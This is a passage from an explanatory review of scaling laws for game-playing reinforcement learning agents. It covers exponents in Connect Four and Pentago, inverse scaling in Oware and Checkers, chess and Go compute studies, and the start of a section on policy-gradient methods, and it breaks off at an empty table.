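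In the earlier *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neumann and Gros tested a different part of the rating method by re-rating their agents with PolyRank. PolyRank uses the data to estimate the curve that links rating differences to win rates, whereas Elo fixes that curve in advance. The trends were still roughly straight but flattened slightly for larger networks, especially in Connect Four, so the Elo formula may account for a little of the straightness.

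The size exponent also depends on the randomness in the rating games. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) reused the trained Connect Four agents and changed only the match temperature. The exponent changed even at temperatures low enough that the agents' chance of choosing an optimal move stayed the same. They attribute this to a change in which positions come up. At low temperatures, agents replay a few popular games, while at higher ones they reach many more positions. The published exponent of 0.88 is therefore specific to a match temperature of 0.25, and the same networks could give a different one at another temperature.

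### Why network loss was a poor guide to strength

Scaling laws for language models usually track loss on test data, which takes less compute to measure than a rating from thousands of games. To measure test loss in Connect Four, Neumann and Gros generated positions by playing random moves, labelled them with the perfect solver, and calculated how far each fully trained network was from the right answers.

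Elo rose steadily with network size, but neither part of the loss tracked this gain in playing strength. Loss on the value estimate changed very little, first falling and then rising as networks grew. Loss on the move probabilities fell, but it stayed far above the minimum for every network, and the smallest networks did worse than a uniform guess over the legal moves.

The choice of positions seems to explain much of this. Agents train on positions from their own games, and random moves lead to positions that competent players rarely reach. In the 2024 follow-up, Neumann and Gros took positions from the training games of several agents and again labelled them with the solver. Larger networks had clearly lower value loss on these positions, so size did improve their evaluations, but the random positions were a poor test of this.

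Another experiment shows directly that better value estimates lead to better play. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained networks without tree search. For each position, the training target was the value of the best position reachable in one move. The networks' value estimates were more accurate than those of AlphaZero networks trained on the same number of positions. When Boige and colleagues used these estimates in place of AlphaZero's own in its search, and kept its move probabilities and number of simulations the same, the agents made fewer errors against perfect solvers in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex.

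Lower loss on relevant positions therefore goes with stronger play, but none of these results gives a formula for converting loss into playing strength. For now, fitting a scaling law for playing strength requires games between agents.

### Fixed compute per move

Every agent ran the same number of simulations per move, so larger networks used more compute during play, as in Hex. Neumann and Gros removed this advantage in a further test on Connect Four by giving fully trained agents equal compute per move. The smallest networks could then run up to about a hundred times as many simulations as the largest.

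Elo still rose with size among the smaller networks, but the trend broke down for large ones, which could run too few simulations. With more compute per move, the trend held up to larger sizes. At the highest compute levels, a new power law held for all but the very largest networks, with an exponent well below 0.88. The lower exponent makes sense because extra search made up for part of what the small networks lacked.

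The allocation law gives the strongest agent for a training budget, assuming play-time compute can grow with the network. If a time limit prevents that, a smaller network with more search may be the better choice.

### Do the two games form a universality class?

Neumann and Gros suggested that the matching exponents might be a sign of "universality classes" of games. The term comes from physics, where very different systems, such as certain fluids and magnets, can share the same exponents near a phase transition because the exponents don't depend on the systems' small-scale details. If games fell into such classes, a researcher could measure the exponent in a game that needs little compute and use it for every other game in the class.

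The result counts against the idea that a game's exponent depends mainly on the number of legal moves. Pentago has up to 41 times as many legal moves as Connect Four, yet the exponents differ by at most 0.01. But two games are too few to show what defines the class or which games fall outside it, and these two have a lot in common. As Neumann and Gros pointed out in 2024, both are line-completion games in which players keep adding pieces to an initially empty board. The boards are also similar in size, with 42 and 36 cells, and the first player wins both games with perfect play.

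The stronger reason for caution is that the same researchers had already measured both games' size exponents with the same library and found them far apart.

| | Earlier experiment | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 (4,000 for the deeper network) | 10,000 |
| Temperature drop, Connect Four | 5 turns | 15 turns |
| Temperature drop, Pentago | 5 turns | 5 turns |
| Random seeds | 4 | 6 |
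| Size exponent, Connect Four | 0.35 (0.43 for the deeper network) | 0.88 |
| Size exponent, Pentago | 0.65 | 0.87 |

In that earlier experiment, Neumann and Gros concluded that the exponent was "specific to the type of game". They also believed that they had trained the largest networks to convergence, though the main experiment shows that exponents keep rising well beyond 2,000 steps. Longer training probably accounts for most of the increase in Pentago, where the temperature drop stayed the same. The increase in Connect Four was more than twice as large, but there the temperature drop also came later, so the two experiments don't show how much each change contributed. The exponents matched only after Neumann and Gros had changed the temperature drop in Connect Four but not in Pentago, and they didn't report how the exponents vary with that setting. Nothing suggests that they chose the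 new value to produce the match, since they tuned it for learning within the allotted steps.

The agreement also depends on measuring size in parameters. Going from 4 to 256 neurons per layer multiplies the parameter count by about 380 in Connect Four but only about 150 in Pentago, where the wide output layer holds much of a small network's parameters. If size is measured by layer width instead, the same results give average exponents of roughly 1.26 for Connect Four and 1.05 for Pentago. Parameter count is the more natural measure because it largely determines how much compute a forward pass needs. But reasonable choices like this one can change the exponents by much more than the 0.01 difference between them.

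Connect Four and Pentago also shared an algorithm, a code library and a search budget of 300 simulations per move. Hex, with a different implementation and networks that grew in depth as well as width, gave a compute exponent of about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not say whether the game or the set-up caused the difference. Boige and colleagues give reason to expect that changing the algorithm would affect some games more than others. Using one codebase, they compared their search-free method with AlphaZero at 512 simulations per move in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, though they did not measure scaling exponents. On a scale from −1 to 1, the search-free agents averaged −0.09 in Connect Four, a narrow loss, and +0.38 in Hex, a clear win. AlphaZero's value estimates also became more accurate as the number of simulations rose from 32 to 512, so the quality of learning at 300 simulations may differ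 from that at other search budgets.

Neumann and Gros wrote that the evidence for power laws matters more than the values of the exponents. They compared their work to the first language-model scaling laws, whose exponents changed when later researchers tuned the learning-rate schedule. They expected three untested settings to matter most: the number of search simulations, how often the network trains, and how often the updated network replaces the one used for self-play.

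## Oware and Checkers: larger networks that play worse

In their early experiment, Neumann and Gros trained networks on Oware as well as Connect Four and Pentago. Oware is a two-player game in which each player has a row of six pits, and each pit starts with four seeds. On each turn, a player picks up all the seeds in one of their own pits and drops them one by one into the pits that follow. If the last seed brings an opponent's pit to two or three seeds, the player captures them. The first player to capture 25 seeds wins.

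After 2,000 training steps, Oware resembled Connect Four and Pentago. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the size exponent of 0.45 fell between those of the other two games. But Neumann and Gros warned that this trend would eventually stop holding for large networks unless the hyperparameters that control learning were adjusted as networks grew.

In their next experiment, which used 10,000 steps, Oware agents improved with size at first, but the largest ones were clearly weaker than some smaller ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, which Neumann and Gros posted in December 2024 and revised in October 2025, added Checkers and reported the same reversal. The agents for both games were trained with the code and settings that had produced clean power laws in Connect Four and Pentago.

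This is inverse scaling, meaning that performance falls as model size or compute grows. Something must have gone wrong in training, because a larger network of this kind can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, and so has the capacity to play at least as well.

| | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average game length, in moves | 25.4 | 16.8 | 100 |
| Network input | zeros and ones | zeros and ones | 14 whole numbers |
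| Games that fit in the replay buffer | about 2,600 | about 3,900 | about 660 |
| Size exponent | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Compute exponent | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

(The third row divides the buffer's 65,536 positions by the average game length.)

The Oware exponents are less certain than the others. Neumann and Gros fitted the size exponent to the networks below the reversal, and it was still rising when training ended, so the true value is probably above 0.75. The compute exponent comes from a frontier that the largest networks never reached. That frontier is a straight line over several orders of magnitude of compute. This is a little worrying, because someone who saw only the frontier would find a regular scaling law and not know that adding parameters had started to make play worse.

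### Why a few positions dominate the training data

Neumann and Gros looked for an explanation in how often each board position comes up. If one lists the positions in a large set of games from the most common to the rarest, their frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts. The frequency S of the item at rank n is

S(n) ∝ 1/n^α

With α = 1, the tenth item on the list is a tenth as common as the first.

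A branching game tree is enough to produce this pattern. Take a simplified game that lasts K turns, with b equally likely moves on each turn and only one route to each position. There are b^t possible positions after t turns, and each turns up in one game out of b^t. With seven moves per turn, as at the start of Connect Four, the 7 positions after the first move each appear in a seventh of all games. The next 49 each appear in one game out of 49, and the next 343 in one out of 343. So the ranked list is a staircase in which each step is seven times as long as the one before it and a seventh as high. Neumann and Gros prove that the frequency at rank n always lies between

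1 / (K·[(b − 1)n + b])

and b times that amount. For large n, both limits fall in proportion to 1/n, so the staircase follows a Zipf's law with exponent 1.

The rules of real games turn the steps into a smoother slope, even when the moves are random. Preferring some moves over others also smooths it, unless the preference is so strong that nearly every game is the same. When trained agents played, the exponents ranged from 0.75 to 1.05 across the four games and varied very little with network size within each game. Other researchers had already found Zipf's law in human chess and Go openings. AlphaZero learns without human games, so human taste or opening fashions can't explain the pattern in its play.

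### From Zipf's law to a scaling exponent

The link to scaling comes from a theory of language models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, and that training adds the most frequently used ones first. Suppose a case needs the k-th quantum with probability proportional to 1/k^α, and that learning a quantum reduces the loss on the cases that need it by ΔL. A network that has learned the first n quanta still pays ΔL on every case that needs a later one. Adding up those cases gives

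L − L∞ ≈ ΔL · n^(1−α) / [(α − 1) · ζ(α)]

Here L∞ is the loss that no network can remove, and ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (The multiplier in Neumann and Gros's version mixes two notations for α, but the power of n is the same.) If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network size N, and

L − L∞ ∝ 1 / N^(α−1)

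The Zipf exponent minus one is therefore the exponent at which loss falls with size. This gives sensible numbers for language models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate by Michaud and colleagues that the Zipf exponent is about 1.24 for the quanta in a model from Pythia, a family of open language models. Ten times the parameters would then cut the removable loss by about 42%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the same idea to derive a joint law in which both the number of parameters and the amount of distinct training text limit how many quanta a model can learn.

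The formula works poorly for board games. At α = 1.05, the top of the measured range, ten times the parameters would remove only 11% of the loss. At 1 or below, the sum over an endless list of quanta doesn't converge, and the formula gives no power law. Yet strength in Connect Four rises steeply with size. The theory could still be right, because the measured exponents describe playing strength rather than loss, and board positions are only stand-ins for quanta. A network that learns to spot a threat, for example, can use that skill in thousands of positions. But subtracting one from a game's Zipf exponent doesn't give its Elo slope, and Neumann and Gros accept that a full theory connecting the two is still missing.

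### Two checks in Connect Four

The theory does make a looser prediction, that networks should learn common positions before rare ones. To test it, Neumann and Gros measured the error of each network's value estimates at every rank. The error rose steadily from common positions to rare ones, whereas the simplest form of the theory predicts a sudden jump at the rank where a network runs out of capacity. They attribute the lack of a jump to the overlap between positions.

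The common positions are the hard ones. They come early in the game, with a huge tree of continuations still ahead, and the time a conventional solver needs to evaluate a position drops exponentially with rank. A network that learned the easiest positions first would have shown the opposite pattern, so frequency seems to matter more than difficulty here. The trend also held when the perfect solver supplied the right answers, which means noisy game results alone don't explain it.

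The second check was more ambitious. Nobody can change the Zipf exponent of English, but an experimenter can change it in a board game by adjusting how randomly the agents move. After a search, an agent picks each move with probability proportional to

(number of visits)^(1/T)

where T is the match temperature. If the search has given one move 60 visits and another 40, the agent chooses the first 60% of the time at T = 1, about 84% of the time at T = 0.25 and about 98% of the time at T = 0.1. Neumann and Gros's temperature test on trained Connect Four networks, which changed the size exponent, also tracked the Zipf exponent.

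Above a temperature of about 0.5, agents made more mistakes as the temperature rose, and only the size exponent changed. Below 0.5, the average chance of choosing an optimal move was constant, but the size exponent still changed, and the Zipf curve became steeper beyond the most popular games as the temperature fell. Neumann and Gros describe the link between the exponent and the curve as "strictly causal".

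That conclusion seems too strong. The average chance of playing well can stay constant while the play changes a lot. At T = 1, an agent that slightly prefers a bad move in some position will often avoid it by chance. At T = 0.1, it makes the same mistake almost every time, and an opponent whose habits lead to that position will beat it repeatedly. Results between pairs of agents then become more lopsided, which could alter the fitted ratings even without the mechanism that the theory describes.

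There are two further limits. The relation between the exponents was curved, although the theory predicts a straight line. Also, at temperatures below 0.05, a few popular games supplied 75–90% of all the positions visited. Neumann and Gros measured the Zipf exponent on the rest of the curve, so it is hard to say how much that part influenced the results.

Perhaps more importantly, the networks themselves never changed. The experiment tests whether the mix of positions at evaluation affects the measured exponent, and it gives good evidence that changing how agents choose moves can affect it. But it can't test whether the mix of positions in training determines what networks of different sizes learn, which is needed to explain the Oware result.

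### Games that run out of pieces

In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill an empty board. The number of possible positions keeps growing, so nearly all the common positions occur early in the game. In Oware and Checkers, players start from a fixed position and remove pieces. The game trees spread out at first, then narrow as the board empties.

The number of possible Oware positions falls sharply as players capture seeds. Ignoring the score, there are about 417 million ways to place 24 seeds in the twelve pits, but only 364 ways to place three. Some games end well before only three seeds are left, since 25 captures are enough to win, but close games tend to continue until few seeds remain. Many different games therefore reach the same small set of endings, which become some of the most common positions in the training data.

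In Neumann and Gros's Oware data, the frequencies of roughly the first hundred ranked positions follow Zipf's law. The curve then flattens into a bump, where positions have nearly equal frequencies, before falling again at its earlier rate. The share of late-game positions jumps from zero to more than 80% at the start of the bump. Checkers has the same kind of late-game positions, but their share rises gradually and bends the frequency curve only at very high ranks.

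For all but the largest networks, the value loss in Oware jumps at the same place, rising by up to a factor of ten where late-game positions start to predominate. Most of these positions are nearly finished games, so these networks again do worst on positions that are far easier for a conventional search than an opening. The largest networks have no such jump, but their loss on openings is higher.

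### Openings learned and then forgotten

Splitting the Oware positions into two groups makes the trade plain.

| Oware positions | Larger networks compared with smaller ones | Largest network during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early game | higher loss | improves, stalls, then gets worse |
| Late game | lower loss | improves throughout |
| All together | lower loss at the ranks where late positions dominate | improves on average |

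Losing accuracy in the opening to gain it in the endgame makes an agent weaker, because the search needs the network more in the opening. Near the end of an Oware game, there are few legal moves and few turns left, so a tree search can find the best move by brute force even if the network is no help. In the opening, the search can't reach positions near the end of the game and has to rely on the network's evaluations. The overall loss doesn't show this problem, because it fell even as the network became less accurate in the opening.

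The theory of quanta does not predict forgetting, because it implies that a larger network should learn everything a smaller one does and more. Neumann and Gros therefore added a second part to their explanation, that the right answers change during self-play. An opening that wins against a weak player may lose against a stronger one, so the value a network should give it shifts as the agents improve. But a position with three seeds left has almost the same value whoever is playing.

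They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose a small network has room for only the most common positions, nearly all of them openings, while a large one has also learned thousands of endings. If the values of the openings then change, the small network's estimates become wrong for almost every position it has learned, so its loss rises sharply and training pushes it to relearn the openings. The large network's estimates are still right for most of its positions. If the change has also reduced its usable capacity, as can happen when shifting targets leave neurons inactive, it could relearn the openings only by forgetting some endings. It may therefore continue to evaluate endings well and openings badly.

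This explanation fits the loss curves, particularly the rise and fall of opening knowledge within a single run. It would also explain why Oware scaled cleanly after only 2,000 training steps, when the large networks had had less time to forget openings. However, Neumann and Gros call the mechanism hypothetical. Their most direct test was to remove all late turns from the training data, which should help if late positions crowd out openings, but this did not eliminate the reversal.

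They suggest that what the networks over-learn only partly overlaps with late positions. Their analysis also excludes positions that appeared only once in training, which are the majority, and this can distort the results. When they sorted Oware and Checkers positions by the difference in captured pieces, they got a smooth exponential decline, which changed markedly once they dropped the rare positions. The late positions they studied may therefore result from the problem rather than cause it.

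The loss curves for openings are also weaker evidence of forgetting than they appear to be. The Connect Four check used a perfect solver, but the split for Oware uses training loss, which compares the network's estimate with the result of a self-play game. Suppose an opening leads to a win (scored 1) in half of an agent's games and a loss (scored −1) in the other half. The best possible estimate is zero, and its average squared error is 1. If the same opening wins 90% of the time in another agent's games, the best estimate is 0.8 and the error is only 0.36. Two networks can have very different losses on openings even if both judge them as well as possible. However, this wouldn't easily explain why the largest networks lose to smaller ones.

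### Does the reversal come from the game or the settings?

Neumann and Gros trained another set of Oware agents with different hyperparameters, and the new agents reached higher ratings. The first set was therefore still well short of perfect play when its ratings began to fall, so the decline cannot be explained by the agents reaching that limit, as the best Connect Four agents did.

This rerun is also the best evidence that the settings matter, because the agents got stronger at the same game. Neumann and Gros conclude from it only that the ceiling was not the cause. They mention the rerun only in a figure caption and do not list the changed settings, even in the appendix, so no one can tell whether the improvement came from a different learning rate, a larger buffer, more search or something else.

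In 2022, Neumann and Gros first suspected the set-up. They pointed out that Oware networks receive a list of seed counts, while networks for Connect Four and Pentago receive only zeros and ones. They had seen large networks fail in the same way on a toy problem with decimal inputs. Those networks trained without trouble once Neumann and Gros added a rule from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which let a new network take over self-play only after it had beaten the current one. OpenSpiel's AlphaZero lacked this rule, and Neumann and Gros did not report trying it on Oware.

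The input format probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because larger networks also played worse at Checkers, whose board OpenSpiel normally encodes in zeros and ones. The lack of a test between old and new networks is a more plausible cause. It is also consistent with the later explanation, since a network that had forgotten its openings would tend to fail such a test and so would not be used to generate training data.

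Game length may matter too. Every game had the same buffer size and the same number of new positions per training step, but all the positions from one match share a single result. An Oware match lasts about 100 moves, so the buffer held the results of only about 660 matches, a quarter as many as in Connect Four and a sixth as many as in Pentago. Over the full 10,000 steps, Oware networks learned from about 660,000 results, compared with 2.6 million in Connect Four. Large networks are good at fitting their training data, and in Oware that data contained fewer independent results. Neumann and Gros did not test this explanation, but it shows that the same settings can make training much harder in one game than in another.

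The reversal probably depends on both the game and the training settings. Identical settings gave clean laws in two games and reversals in two others, so the game clearly matters. But four games are too few to show that the narrowing tree is the reason, because Oware also has longer games and a different kind of input. And if a change of settings can make Oware agents stronger, the size at which larger networks start to play worse may not be a fixed property of Oware. Zheng and colleagues found a local reversal in Craftax with an algorithm that doesn't use tree search, so not all reversals require it.

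If larger networks play worse in Oware and Checkers because games converge on a small set of endings, as Neumann and Gros propose, then larger networks should not start to lose strength in chess or Go for this reason. Go usually ends with a crowded board, and checkmate in chess can come while many pieces are still in play, so neither game converges in this way.

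## Chess and Go: whether small-game laws reach full-size games

The compute frontiers described so far all come from small games. Chess and Go are much harder to study this way, partly because neither has a perfect solver like the one that explained the plateau in Connect Four. Without one, a plateau in chess could just as easily mean that the networks are too small or that training has stalled.

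The draws that compress the Elo scale in chess are another obstacle. According to the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, an evaluation of 0.0 means a nearly 100% chance of a draw between equal opponents. (Go rarely has this problem, because the usual scoring gives White an extra half point.)

Chess also takes far more compute than Hex, on which Jones was able to train about 200 networks. *Chessformer* (2026) says that generating self-play games is by far the most compute-intensive part of AlphaZero's method. Its networks instead learned from games saved from a 2024 run of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Reusing saved games is a sensible way to compare network designs, but it can't show how strength grows with self-play compute.

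### Were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero too small?

Neumann and Gros extrapolated their allocation law, which they had fitted to Connect Four and Pentago, to the training budgets of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Both networks were far smaller than the optimal size the law gives for those budgets. If the law held for chess, shogi and Go, networks up to 100 times as large would have played better after the same training time.

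They saw a possible sign of this in the two systems' training curves, which have long tails with little improvement. Agents on a compute frontier stop training well before that stage, so a larger network might have made better use of the compute.

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the exponent. With Oware's allocation exponent of 0.49 instead of 0.62, both systems still fall below the line, but by much less. This difference in exponent has little effect within the measured range, but the effect grows with extrapolation. If two lines with these exponents met at the largest Connect Four budgets, they would differ by a factor of 1.35 at ten times that compute and by a factor of eight at ten million times.

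The networks also differ in architecture. Neumann and Gros used fully connected networks, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication per evaluation. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the board, so each parameter in a convolutional layer takes part in about 361 multiplications on a 19×19 Go board and about 64 on a chess board. A convolutional network therefore needs far more compute per evaluation than a fully connected one with the same number of parameters.

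Neumann and Gros warned that the architecture might matter, and the difference in architecture alone could explain the result. If the best network size depends on compute per evaluation rather than parameter count, a Go network with a hundredth of the predicted parameters would be more than large enough. The small-game experiments can't show which measure is right, because the two are proportional in fully connected networks. Chess and Go also have bigger boards and different ways to win, which is another reason to treat the factor of 100 as a hypothesis.

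When time per move is limited, as compute was in the Connect Four test, a smaller network can partly compensate for its size by searching more. Bertil Braun tested this in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* by training a network of 474,000 parameters on games from a teacher about 13 times its size. With 64 searches per move each, the small network trailed by 291 Elo. In the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the small network could run 186, and it still trailed by 166 Elo. It matched the teacher's 64-search strength at 850 searches, when both networks did the same amount of arithmetic per move.

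A larger network and more search were about equally good uses of play-time compute when measured in FLOPs, but the larger network was better on real hardware. Because the small network learned from the teacher's games, the test doesn't show which size would have learned more from a given training budget.

### Sixty years of chess and Go programs

Chess and Go have a long record of programs with known ratings and hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) used this record in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* to fit Elo against the logarithm of computing power.

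| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1957–2019 | from 1990 |
| Data points in the fit | 31 | 104 |
| Measure of computing power | positions searched per second | floating-point operations per second |
| Elo per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| Share of Elo variation explained | 88% | 49% |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |

The chess slope is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that the builders of IBM's Deep Blue expected when planning the hardware to beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Both fitted slopes correspond to exponents of about 0.6, close to the 0.55 that Neumann and Gros measured in Connect Four. Fogelson and colleagues list the historical series with the Hex, Connect Four and Pentago results as examples of the same relationship.

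The similar numbers measure different things. The historical series records how fast a program computed while it played, not how much compute went into training it. Most of the chess programs relied on evaluation rules written by people and had no training phase like AlphaZero's. Jones found a rate at which training compute and play-time compute can be traded for each other in Hex, but there is no such rate for converting the historical slope.

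The programs also improved for reasons other than faster hardware. Suppose that computing power grows by *h* orders of magnitude a year, that each order of magnitude adds *a* Elo points, and that better algorithms add another *g* points a year. A straight-line fit of Elo against the logarithm of computing power then gives a slope of

a + g/h

In chess, *h* was 0.14, so if algorithms had contributed just 10 points a year, they would have added about 70 points (10/0.14) to the slope.

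Thompson and colleagues attribute the unexplained 12% of the variation in chess to other factors, such as algorithmic improvements independent of computing power. But this share leaves out any algorithmic progress that happened alongside hardware growth. In Go, Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, and in 2008 the creators of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers. A regression on computing power alone attributes the whole improvement in play to hardware. Thompson and colleagues come closer to recognizing this in their conclusion, where they say the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

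Tests at a fixed thinking time suggest that algorithms contributed a lot. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the developers' own measurements, includes tournaments between versions 7 and 15 of the engine. With equal time, version 15 finished 555 to 661 Elo above version 7, depending on the opening positions. At Thompson and colleagues' slope, a program would need at least 200 times as much computing power to gain that much. (Part of the improvement comes from a neural network that the developers added in version 12, and its training compute doesn't count as thinking time.)

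### A chess system trained for $43

Braun's main experiment is more like the small-game studies, because the system learned chess entirely from self-play. It trained for 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs, which cost $43.20 to rent. In that time it played 3.25 million games, with an estimated 100 billion search simulations. The final network has 6.3 million parameters. Braun then varied the number of searches per move.

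| Searches per move | Benchmark Elo | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Braun estimated the ratings from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move, and took Stockfish's ratings at those limits from a chart in Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021). Estimates based on two different Stockfish opponents differed by 128 points at 100 searches but by only four at 100,000. The gains clearly shrink as searches increase, but the rate is uncertain for shallow searches. The deepest searches also explored up to 16 branches in parallel, which saves time but makes each search slightly less effective.

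Other engines of this type have shown a similar decline. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling*, reported that a Leela Chess Zero network gained only 1 to 7 Elo per doubling above 400,000 positions per move. This was an informal forum post about an early network, so the threshold probably doesn't apply to current ones.

None of these figures is a training exponent. Braun's run can't be used to estimate one because the network, the number of searches per move and the replay buffer all grew during training.

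The run did reach a plateau. Braun compared three late snapshots at two search budgets, with 100 games for each rating.

| Snapshot | Elo at 64 searches | Elo at 400 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2,331 | 2,710 |
| 960 | 2,335 | 2,714 |
| 1020 | 2,347 | 2,658 |

Differences this small are within the noise of 100-game matches. In a separate 9.2-hour continuation of training, the last 14 ratings averaged only three points higher than the first 14. Braun expects further training with the same recipe to add tens of points rather than hundreds.

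Single runs in the small games levelled off too, so a plateau in one run isn't evidence against a scaling law. A better test is whether a larger network becomes stronger. Braun continued training with a larger network that initially made the same predictions as the existing one, and it matched the old strength without clearly surpassing it. But judging by its layers, the larger network had only about 1.6 times as many parameters. Even if the size exponent from Connect Four held, that increase would add only about 75 Elo after full training, and the continued training was short. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a network 100 times as large would help.

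Braun also doubted that training settings carry over between games. Tuning the chess system on 7×7 or 9×9 Go would have taken less compute, but in trial games the first player had a strong advantage, the games were short and the value estimates were easy to learn. Braun judged that the best settings for such games were unlikely to suit chess.

A technique from KataGo, an efficient Go program, also failed to show a benefit in chess. KataGo plays most moves after a quick search and runs full searches on a random minority, which supply the main training targets. This makes sense in Go, where games are long and finishing one takes a lot of computation. In Braun's chess version, the quick searches took 43% of the search effort, but the system did not use their positions as main training targets. The extra finished games did not demonstrably make up for that loss.

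### How much a doubling of search adds

Engine developers often measure the value of search by playing an engine against a copy of itself that has twice the thinking time. Ed Schröder did this for 11 engines in *time odds matches* (2021). The table shows five of them, with wins per loss calculated from their scores and draw rates.

| Engine | Approximate rating | Elo gain, 1 to 2 seconds | Draws | Wins per loss | Elo gain, 8 to 16 seconds | Draws | Wins per loss |
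|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 84% | 5.1 | 24 | 89% | 4.4 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 65% | 6.1 | 54 | 76% | 4.4 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 58% | 7.5 | 64 | 69% | 3.8 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2,900 | 120 | 46% | 4.4 | 71 | 53% | 2.5 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 39% | 3.6 | 112 | 44% | 3.5 |

A gain of 121 points per doubling corresponds to an exponent of about 1, and a gain of 24 points to about 0.2. Chess therefore has no single exponent for play-time compute, even when the same person runs all the tests.

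Judged by Elo, strong engines gain much less from extra time than weak ones. Wins per loss tell a different story. Stockfish 14's first doubling adds less than a third as many points as Fruit's, yet Stockfish won 5.1 games for every loss and Fruit only 3.6. To see how both can be true, let *d* be the share of draws and *w* the number of wins per loss. The expected score is

E = d/2 + (1 − d) · w/(1 + w)

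If one side wins five games for every one it loses, it leads by 280 Elo when there are no draws, 147 when 40% of games are drawn, and 37 when 84% are drawn.

Draws can change which engine seems to benefit more from extra compute. Schröder concluded that Komodo Dragon 2.5 scales much better than Stockfish 14, because Dragon gained 52 points from the first doubling and Stockfish gained 38. But Dragon won 4.1 games per loss, fewer than Stockfish's 5.1.

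Draws don't explain the whole decline, however. In a forum discussion of the experiment, *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (2021), Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team suggested that the ratio of wins to losses might rise with more thinking time. But between the shortest and longest times Schröder tested, the ratio fell for ten of the eleven engines, though in some cases only slightly. Extra search does seem to become less valuable, but Elo exaggerates the effect.

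Adam Hair's figures for another engine, Gaviota, separate the two effects more precisely. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, he reported the Elo gain from doubling the search at budgets from 2,000 to 128,000 positions per move. Across that range, the gain fell from 194 to 124 Elo with draws included, but only from 265 to 245 without them.

At very high levels of play, the benefit of extra compute may not show up in chess match results at all. *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns* describes a test in which one copy of Stockfish 14 had 12 times as much time as the other, both on 32 processor threads. All 12 games were drawn, though 12 games are far too few to measure a small advantage.

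One remedy is to start games from unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws. Stockfish's developers matched version 17 against version 14 and gave version 14 up to eight times its original thinking time. Their results imply the following gains for version 14 per doubling of thinking time.

| Version 17's time per game | Openings | Elo per doubling | Game-pair measure per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
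| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | ordinary | 41 | 64 |
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | unbalanced | 61 | 67 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | ordinary | 21 | 52 |
| 60 seconds, plus 0.6 per move | unbalanced | 39 | 57 |

In the longer games, simply changing the openings nearly doubled the Elo gain. The game-pair measure in the last column is much steadier. Each opening appears in two games with the colours reversed, and the measure compares how many pairs each engine wins, ignoring pairs that finish level. (It uses a different scale from Elo, so only the comparison within each column is meaningful.)

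The developers also estimated how much extra time version 14 needed to play as well as version 17, a measure that doesn't depend on Elo. It needed about six times as long in the short games and 16 times as long in the longer ones. Yet with ordinary openings, the Elo gap at equal time shrank from 108 points in the short games to 72 in the longer ones. Elo gaps could shrink in the same way along a training frontier, hiding progress.

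## Procgen, Dota 2 and a digit task: scaling without tree search

Chess ratings have a fixed meaning in terms of odds, even though draws can hide progress. Video game scores don't, because the points an agent gains from extra skill depend on how the designers award them. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) looked for scaling laws despite this problem. Their agents learned without tree search, so the work tests a different kind of algorithm as well as different tasks.

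### Learning from reward alone

The agents used policy gradient methods. As in AlphaZero, a network outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate, here of the reward still to come. But the agent doesn't search future moves before acting. It runs the network once, draws an action from the probabilities and collects whatever reward follows. Training then makes that action more likely in similar situations if it brought more reward than the value estimate predicted, and less likely if it brought less.

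These updates can easily be too large. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in each round of training. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random play got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

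*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPG, a refinement of PPO that uses separate networks for the action probabilities and the value estimate, so that training one doesn't interfere with the other. Periodically, an extra phase trains the action network to predict values too, while keeping its action probabilities almost constant. This lets it learn useful features from the value network's task.

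Hilton and colleagues used variants of both methods on three kinds of task.

| Task | Method | Parameters | Interactions per run | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
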